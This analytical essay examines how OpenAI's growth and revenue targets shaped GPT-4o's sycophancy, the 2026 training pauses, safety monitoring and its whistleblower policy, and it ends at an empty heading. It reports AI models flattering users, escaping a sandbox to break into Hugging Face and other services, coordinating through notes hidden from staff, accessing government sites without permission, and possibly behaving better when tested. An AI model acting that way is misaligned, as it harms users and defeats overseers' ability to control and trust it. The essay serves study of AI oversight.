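User approval had influenced GPT-4o before April too. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* traces the model's sycophancy to an internal shift towards user feedback and away from professionals' evaluations. The blogger ziyunli, who quotes other passages of the article, says one method was known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on their choices. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers therefore kept using the method in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. If the article is right, employees had objected to the training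 method well before anyone objected to HH.

### The withdrawal, and the version that replaced HH

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it tried to limit the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The full withdrawal began on Monday and took about a day.

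OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version from late March, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding. The company had missed the problem in HH, but it knew about the problem in GG when it restored it for hundreds of millions of people.

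That choice matters for judging the harm. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the harm people attribute to ChatGPT's agreeableness that spring and summer. GG stayed in use longer, but a list of cases doesn't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

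### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give testers' impressions more weight and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

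The promise to measure sycophancy has the best evidence behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on its tests of the model that replaced GPT-4o that August, describes how OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are OpenAI's own figures, but the drop among real users makes it unlikely that the model only learned to pass one test.

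In October 2025, OpenAI said an update to GPT-5, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, had reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. By November, it had added two related risks, mental health and emotional reliance, to the standard safety evaluations it runs before a launch.

It is harder to tell whether a bad result on such tests can stop a launch. When GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, OpenAI reported that its "instant" version did slightly worse on mental health than the October model, though better than the August one. A clearer case came in August 2026, with a new set of default models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, which the company had deliberately made difficult, the share of responses that broke its rules rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models.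 OpenAI called the increase statistically significant and released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users, and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

The release of GPT-5.6 Sol looks a little like April 2025, when good results from users outweighed a warning from elsewhere. But the 2026 trials checked for bad responses rather than user satisfaction, which the 2025 trials had measured. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on self-harm than the default model of May 2026, which broke the rules in 14.8% of responses. The release was therefore defensible, but it shows that a bad score on a behaviour test doesn't automatically block a launch. The reports cover only models that OpenAI released, so they can't show how many it held back.

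The August 2026 report suggests that OpenAI kept its promise to be more open about routine updates, since it discloses several results that got worse. It has sections on emotional reliance and factual errors but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but readers can't use the report to compare the new models with GPT-5 on that measure.

### Code Orange and code red

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users found it colder and felt that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people who had access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

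OpenAI defends such figures by arguing that people return to a product because it is useful. Two months before the Code Orange, the company wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks. It said it cared more about whether users had done what they came for, and that less time in the product often meant the product had worked. It also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, repeated the argument to Hill and Valentino-DeVries and described the company's aim as "healthy engagement".

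People may return to ChatGPT because it is useful or because it flatters them, and the rate of return alone doesn't distinguish the two. Someone who gets a good answer about a lab result in two minutes will probably come back with the next one, and a target for time spent would penalise that answer. But HH also raised the rate of daily return in the A/B tests, and OpenAI concluded within days that it was a worse product.

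OpenAI had another reason for caution. In late 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, the users who add most to an engagement figure include many who are doing badly.

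On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* lists the projects OpenAI would delay, including advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people choose the better of two models' answers. Altman was thus willing to delay a source of revenue to make ChatGPT more popular.

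The memo also asked for "better use of user signals". The Wall Street Journal took this to mean more training on the kind of one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it, because user signals had significantly increased the number of daily users. He had some reason for confidence, since OpenAI could now measure sycophancy and train against it. But the instruction applied to the same part of the training process that had failed in April.

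OpenAI has since reported record numbers of daily and weekly users, which is consistent with meeting the 5% goal but doesn't confirm it. The company missed a larger target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reported that the company was close to that number by mid-2026.

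### A reward for growth or a missing test?

One explanation for the April launch is that OpenAI wanted growth, so it was hard to refuse HH, a version that brought people back every day. The other is that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and that managers would have stopped HH if they had seen a bad score, but had only a few people's impressions to weigh against several good numbers. The post-mortem supports the second explanation. The software developer Simon Willison read it differently and thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers.

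The explanations lead to different remedies. OpenAI has largely fixed the problem if the cause was a missing test, because it has since built one. But if the cause was that growth was rewarded, a new test will help only when managers are willing to lose users over its result. Georgetown Law (2025) recommended that companies tie safety outcomes to the performance metrics of staff and leaders, and publish who authorised each release. In December 2025, a group of state attorneys general sent AI companies a letter asking them to separate decisions about model safety from revenue optimisation. Gizmodo noted that the letter had no legal force.

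Some of the evidence fits both explanations. OpenAI withdrew HH quickly, but its most vocal users hated HH, so a company that cared only about growth might have done the same. GPT-5 is better evidence for the missing-test explanation. Once OpenAI could measure sycophancy, it reduced it sharply, even though this annoyed some users. The Code Orange two months later supports the growth explanation, as does the decision to continue with LUPO after staff had warned about it. The return to GG fits neither explanation well, because OpenAI knew about the fault by then and wanted to keep the model's ability in maths, science and coding.

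The explanations also overlap. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding the measured task does the most damage when the employer can't measure the other task. A company that judges itself by returning users has little reason to hurry a test that might count against a popular model. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests in April 2025 but sped up the work only after HH. Its staff had known of the general danger for years. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was among the employees who debated emotional dependence on chatbots in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology.

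The missing test seems to be the better explanation of how HH passed the formal checks, while the importance of usage seems to better explain why the testers were overruled. Three kinds of evidence could settle the matter. Records of the launch decision would show whether managers discussed the rate at which users returned and whether they knew about the Slack channel. The wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI, five by November 2025, might make such records public. Review and bonus criteria for the product team would show whether anyone stood to gain personally from the launch. The most telling evidence would be a comparison of many launches. If testers' doubts usually stopped updates with flat usage figures but not those with rising figures, usage growth was the deciding factor. If doubts unsupported by a metric were overruled in both cases, the problem was the lack of a way to measure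 what worried the testers.

### Engagement time at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, reportedly adopted the kind of target OpenAI says it avoids. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X, the social network, for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation. Two people told them that from mid-2025 Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok, in meeting after meeting. X had been promoting a similar figure, "user seconds", since at least January 2024, when Fortune (2024) called it odd and apparently vague on purpose.

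In the same period, xAI released companion chatbots with instructions to hold users' attention through emotion, including one instructed to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". xAI also asked staff who trained Grok to agree, in a waiver, to work with sexual and disturbing material, which alarmed some of them. In December 2025, xAI added its image-editing tools to X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images over eleven days around the new year, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first weeks of January than in the same part of December.

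Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. A missing measurement explains much less here than it does at OpenAI, because X's teams named a specific harm that might be illegal, while OpenAI's testers had said that a model felt off. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people. Some of the warnings may never have reached the people who built the tools, because X's safety teams had trouble working out which xAI team to contact. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's questions, and no published document connects the time target to the decision to release the image tools.

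## OpenAI in 2026: training pauses and a revenue target

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep training in 2026. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Constantin reported that its rival Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue in the second quarter. Yet OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models for safety reasons, and it delayed a new model the day before its annual developer conference. Commercial targets therefore don't always prevent a pause. It is less clear whether OpenAI can now stop a project on its staff's judgement, or only after something has visibly gone wrong.

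### Two pauses and a delayed release

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the summer's first stoppage, which was small. The company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that the existing tests did not cover. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

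Also in July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and of four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff described the incident at a security conference on 5 August. They said the AI agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about.

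Larger stoppages followed. OpenAI described the August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the September one in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Beaumont (2026) reported the delayed release for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking |
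| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Announced on 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about security |

The August pause was partial. Product work, some research and smaller training runs continued, but OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, as saying that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

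Astra's test results mattered because the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, had committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. On 7 August OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. When it announced the pause, it also said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September.

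GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, was more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI called its decision a delay, but the headline in the Otago Daily Times was *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

### What the pauses cost

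OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. By November, OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of about $50 billion a year, so even the higher figure is less than three hours' revenue. The estimate doesn't include the engineers' time or the value of the delayed research, which could be much larger.

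The new monitoring is a continuing cost. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems that examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The figure covers only those models, and it varies a lot between tasks. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the overhead, so the company has to absorb it.

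A company that pauses can also fall behind its competitors. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI therefore paused while its closest competitor continued.

### Who decided, and whether objections mattered

OpenAI has not publicly said who ordered either training pause. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all announced the August pause, which suggests that the company's leaders agreed on it but does not show who proposed it.

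The best evidence that employees' objections mattered is Beaumont's report that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had voiced. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI overruled its testers and released the flattering version of GPT-4o. However, Beaumont does not identify the researchers who objected to Astra or say how they raised their concerns, and it isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI argued for releasing Astra on time.

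The evidence for the August pause is indirect. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, they argued that a company or country that slows down alone lets its competitors race ahead, so all of them would have to slow down together, and each would need a way to verify that the others were doing so. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter did not call for an immediate stop or pause.

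akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signatures on the first day. Of 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The number had grown to 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter on 2 August.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did Pachocki, Jain and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces OpenAI's response, which said that the world might at some point need to pace the advance of AI and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools for doing so. Although their own companies' leaders had endorsed the request, 267 people, almost a quarter of the signatories, signed anonymously. Some may have had private reasons.

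The letter may have made it easier for OpenAI to pause, but there is no evidence that it caused the pause. OpenAI went further than the letter asked. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

Resignations may have put more pressure on OpenAI than the letter did. Axios listed four recent departures: the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar; the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke; the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Freedman is an outsider, and Axios does not give the four people's reasons for leaving. But a company that depends on a few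 researchers can lose more if they leave than if it stops training for two weeks, so the threat of resignations could make a pause commercially sensible.

By September, Altman had used an all-staff meeting to raise the possibility of a broader, voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui linked this to employee resignations, warnings from former researchers and the company's disclosures about its agents.

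Staff had already changed the leadership's mind on another subject. That dispute began on 1 June, when the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a draft blog post on AI policy. Lovely described employees forcing Brockman to back down. No comparable set of internal messages about the training pauses has become public.

### Doubts after the pauses

Some employees thought the pauses had not solved the problem. On 3 October, two days after the second one ended, the Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, a safety worker who was leaving OpenAI after three and a half years. 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that Robinson called the company's culture "broken" and wanted AI companies to adopt standards as strict as those of nuclear power plants. He argued that the industry is unfit to build minds that could surpass human intelligence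 because its safety controls fail repeatedly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against Pusateri's assurance, at least for July, because OpenAI's models did something the company had neither intended nor contained. The pauses partly support the assurance, but Robinson's comparison with nuclear power is about what happens before an accident, and OpenAI stopped training only afterwards.

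On 24 November, Axios reported a wider split, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) summarises the report. Researchers at both companies feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused managers of putting the race with competitors first. Some wanted to pause training new models. Others thought people could keep control even if the models became much more capable.

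The researchers' main technical worry was that models can recognise tests and behave better during them. Jain's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra relied on knowing how the model behaves, but a model that hides its faults during tests could pass. A company whose safety team has stop authority might therefore still release a dangerous model.

Amodei replied that speed and safety don't necessarily conflict. He said Anthropic would not speed up training or releases until it was confident enough that its models were safe and under human control, and he promised not to give in to commercial or political pressure. The New Voice of Ukraine's summary includes no direct reply from OpenAI. According to the summary, leaders of both companies justify their investments by the prospect of medical and scientific advances, and warn that China could overtake the United States if American companies held back. Neither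 argument bears on whether a particular model is safe to release.

The interviews show that the disagreement existed, but not how many employees shared the doubts. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Public silence may not mean agreement either, given that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

### Did incidents force the pauses?

One reading is that OpenAI pauses training despite its targets, but only when an incident forces it to. Both pauses came after a model had got out of a restricted environment. The timing of the August pause also fits. OpenAI gave no start date, but on 18 August it described the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it began by 4 August, at least three days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. In that case, the Hugging Face break-in would have started the pause, and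 the rule in the Preparedness Framework could only have reinforced it.

The other reading is that OpenAI now has formal stop authority that works regardless of its commercial targets. The best argument for this is the new monitoring rules. When the system raises a highest-priority alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This shifts the burden of proof to staff who want to continue, from the testers who had to argue for holding a model back in April 2025.

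OpenAI has since extended these controls. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. To find failures before they cause an incident, it has had its own models attack the barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines.

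These rules work best when there is an alert to respond to. An employee who thinks a model's character is subtly wrong, as the testers did in 2025, may have nothing that would trigger one. The research team also helps decide whether to pause a training run, and it may want the run to finish. OpenAI can also change its own rules, as it was already doing with the Preparedness Framework in August.

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence for the second reading, because there is no public sign that the model had caused an incident. Altman was to give the developer conference keynote the next day, so a new model would have been commercially useful. But OpenAI was in its second training pause, had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, and was about to send Brockman to a White House meeting on AI. A release that week would have been unusually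 hard to defend, whoever had the authority to stop it.

Some people suspected a commercial motive for the August pause itself. One reply to Altman's statement brought up OpenAI's weak finances. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September, when demand for Astra led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that are not training a model can serve customers, so a pause might cost less than it seems. But no source shows that OpenAI moved chips from training to serving customers, and postponing its largest training run would have been inconvenient.

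The first reading better fits the evidence on the two training pauses. The GPT-6.1 decision suggests that safety staff had gained influence over releases, but one decision in such an unusual week cannot show that their authority would hold under normal conditions. A costly delay with no recent incident or outside pressure would be a better test. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on market pressures, and those pressures soon increased.

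### Revenue becomes the north star

On 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below target. Brockman sent his memo on "time-discounted revenue" the same day. He had already been changing the commercial side of the company. In August, the month of the first training pause, he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at OpenAI was ending after eight months, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. The article's headline also refers to a "showdown over AI safety".

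The memo made revenue the first consideration for staff, replacing the emphasis on user growth that had shaped ChatGPT in 2025. Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" because the company still has to turn them into revenue. He also wanted most projects to aim for results in about six months instead of two years. He made exceptions for some long-term work, such as drug development, and said OpenAI would keep investing in its most advanced reasoning models.

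Time-discounted revenue is what future sales are worth today. The standard formula is

PV = R / (1 + d)^t

where PV is the present value, R is the revenue, d is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the money arrives. Suppose that one project will bring in $100 million in six months and another $150 million in two years. At a discount rate of 10%, they are worth about $95 million and $124 million, so the slower project wins. At 50%, they are worth about $82 million and $67 million, and the faster one wins. The ranking changes at a rate of about 31%. The published parts of the memo do not give a rate.

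The same formula shows how the target might affect safety. At a discount rate of 30%, delaying $1 billion of income from a model by two weeks reduces its present value by only about $10 million, or 1%. Discounting alone therefore gives a company little reason to avoid a short pause, but the company would lose much more if customers moved to a competitor in the meantime.

Safety research is in a worse position because it usually brings in no revenue, so it counts only through the losses it prevents. At the same discount rate, preventing a $1 billion loss of revenue five years from now is worth about $269 million today, and a team that looks only six months ahead might ignore the loss altogether. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, harm to outsiders that never affects the company's sales does not count at all.

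The memo could also create pressure to reduce the new monitoring. Brockman wrote that revenue depends on efficiency, because a more efficient company can "put compute to revenue-generating purposes". Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise serve customers, so a manager looking for savings would notice a 20% overhead.

*OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes Brockman giving staff grounds to resist some financial pressures. He expected more scrutiny of OpenAI's finances once it became a public company, and told staff to accept the pressures that go with running a disciplined business but to "resist those which get in the way of the mission". OpenAI defines its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so an employee could cite this sentence when asking for a delay. But in the quoted passage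 Brockman does not say who decides when a pressure gets in the way of the mission, or what staff should do if a safe choice would miss a revenue target.

None of the published extracts mentions safety. The full memo does not appear to be public, so Brockman may have discussed safety elsewhere in it. A business memo also need not repeat every company policy, and the rules on monitoring and pauses presumably still apply. Still, the wording is a change from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. In that post, OpenAI said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, which are rigorous arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, as "an aspirational north star".

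The memo is too recent to have had any visible effect on pauses or releases. The revenue shortfall and the decisions of August and September came before it, so it cannot have caused them. Faisal attributes the shortfall to a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2, not to the pauses. If managers at OpenAI come to believe that the pauses reduced revenue, the next pause will be harder to propose.

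## OpenAI's reporting policy and the dismissal of three safety researchers

Now that OpenAI puts revenue first, an employee who wants another training pause has to report the danger to someone who can act on it. The company has had published rules for doing this since 2024. On 1 October 2026, the day its second training pause ended, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said they had followed the company's norms, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

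### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

People who leave a company normally keep their vested shares. In May 2024, journalists revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose those shares if they refused to promise never to criticise the company, or if they later broke that promise. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that Altman had to backtrack. By August he said OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, according to CapEdge.

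The agreements mattered most to people who wanted to resign and explain why, since they would otherwise have been among the freest critics.

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and asked the companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. About half of the signatories were anonymous.

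OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and safety leaders. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline, called the Integrity Line, to April 2024, two months before the letter. But a hotline doesn't let anyone go public when internal reports fail, and OpenAI still does not allow that. It forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason.

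Whistleblowers also alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegal and could stop staff from reporting safety concerns to regulators. According to Longterm Wiki, a US senator wrote to Altman in August 2024 to ask for records of how OpenAI had changed the agreements and of employees' requests to make disclosures.

### The reporting policy, old and new

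OpenAI set out its Raising Concerns Policy in a three-page document in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report dangers at AI companies, calls OpenAI the first leading AI developer to publish such a policy. OpenAI replaced the document with a much longer version on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

| Question | October 2024 | January 2026 |
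|---|---|---|
| Who can report? | Officers, employees and extended workers | Anyone working for OpenAI, including interns; in the EU also former employees, job applicants, suppliers and others |
| Which AI safety concerns count? | Violations of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern that a model, product or service could cause harm |
| Who handles an objection to a launch? | The team responsible for the subject | Compliance staff, with subject experts |
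| What does the reporter hear back? | Feedback case by case | Misconduct: an update within 30 days. Safety: notice that the review has ended, with no deadline |
| Can people report anonymously? | Yes, and staff may not try to identify the reporter | Yes, but without an explicit ban on trying to identify the reporter |
| Who outside the company can receive a report? | Government agencies | Government agencies and legislators, with California's attorney general given as an example |
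| What is retaliation? | Forbidden but not defined | Forbidden and defined, with "performance management" excluded |

The broader definition of a safety concern is the biggest improvement. Its examples include "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" and misleading outputs that could cause harm. It would probably cover the concern of the testers who thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o felt "slightly off". Under the 2024 policy, which was in force at the time, they had no violation to report. An objection to a launch counted as a concern about a business decision, and OpenAI would have referred it to the team in charge of the subject, which could well have been the team that wanted to launch.

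Outside the EU, the policy's definition of who can use the internal reporting channel does not include former employees. An American who resigns over a danger therefore loses access to that channel but can still go to a regulator.

OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary discussions about research, products and launches, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. Employees can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line "at any time", for example if they feel uncomfortable with the normal route. But OpenAI also asks those who disagree with a decision to consider whether the decision-makers had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated the matter properly. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is sensible advice for most disputes at work, but it could discourage someone who has lost an argument about a launch, since decision-makers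 can meet all three conditions and still release a dangerous model.

### What happens to a safety report

OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. It investigates credible allegations of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment. Investigators aim to acknowledge a report within two business days. They collect documents, interview the people involved and try to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. In serious cases, OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee.

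When someone raises a safety concern, Compliance and the subject experts check whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They can then close the matter as a business or policy decision that involved the appropriate people, or refer it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

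The reviewers therefore check how OpenAI made the decision and need not judge whether it was right. The managers who released the flattering version of GPT-4o might have passed such a review, because they had the authority to decide and knew that testers had doubts. A review would have helped if it had told them something new, such as that staff were discussing sycophancy by name on Slack. Compliance also has no stated power to delay a launch while it looks into a concern. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o release in two days, so even the 30-day limit for misconduct would have been far too long.

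Some safety problems can count as both safety concerns and misconduct. OpenAI's first example of a safety concern is failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, but an intentional violation of an AI safety policy is misconduct. An employee who sees a team skip a required test may not know whether the team did so intentionally, yet the team's intent determines whether anyone formally investigates.

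AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the old policy, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations. AIWI praised the new deadlines as an answer to its complaint about poor communication with whistleblowers, but the deadlines appear only in the part on misconduct, so someone who reports a dangerous model has no date by which to expect a reply.

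AIWI also found serious gaps. OpenAI doesn't explain how independent Compliance is of the legal and personnel departments and of executives. Someone who reports a concern and disagrees with the outcome has no right of appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee. The policy leaves out several commitments that California law requires, though OpenAI may honour them in practice. It is also unclear whether the promise against retaliation gives employees any protection they could enforce in court beyond what the law already provides. Most US technology companies employ people "at will", so the company can dismiss an employee for almost any reason, and employment contracts usually preserve that freedom.

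AIWI therefore advises employees with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it internally. It cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because it could be that high simply because nearly all whistleblowers report internally. The advice still makes sense, since the law may not cover a given safety concern and a lawyer can check whether it does.

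### Performance reviews and retaliation

OpenAI defines retaliation as adverse action against someone for using their rights under the policy, or action meant to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples are dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and deliberate isolation. They do not include a worse performance rating, and the definition ends: "Retaliation does not include honest feedback or performance management."

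A company needs some exclusion of this kind, because otherwise an employee who expected a bad review could file a report and then call any criticism retaliation. The word "honest" limits the exclusion. If a manager invents poor performance to punish someone for reporting a danger, the feedback isn't honest, and the employee can argue that the rating is retaliation. But the employee would have to show the manager's motive, and it is unclear whether "honest" applies to performance management as well as to feedback.

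The exclusion matters more when the manager does not want to punish anyone. Suppose an engineer raises a safety concern in good faith, the launch slips by a month and the team misses its target. The manager gives everyone on the team a lower rating, including the engineer, because the target was part of the review. The engineer has lost money by objecting, but because the manager applied the usual criteria, this looks like ordinary performance management and the policy probably offers no remedy. Even if the policy protected perfectly against dismissal, the hypothetical engineer from the first section could still lose a bonus.

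OpenAI could close this gap without protecting poor performers. It could exclude delays caused by a good-faith safety concern when it judges whether a team met its target, or ask someone outside the team to check the next rating of anyone who has reported such a concern. Currently, Compliance may contact people 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, but mainly in cases such as harassment or retaliation, and a performance review may come later.

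AIWI's assessment does not discuss the exclusion, and there is no public case of an OpenAI manager relying on it. How much OpenAI's performance reviews depend on launches or revenue is also not public. The clause is therefore a weakness in the written policy, but only OpenAI has the information needed to judge how much it matters in practice.

The policy also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct. This covers an engineer who refuses to falsify a test result, but not one who refuses to work on a lawful project they consider too dangerous.

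### Three dismissals

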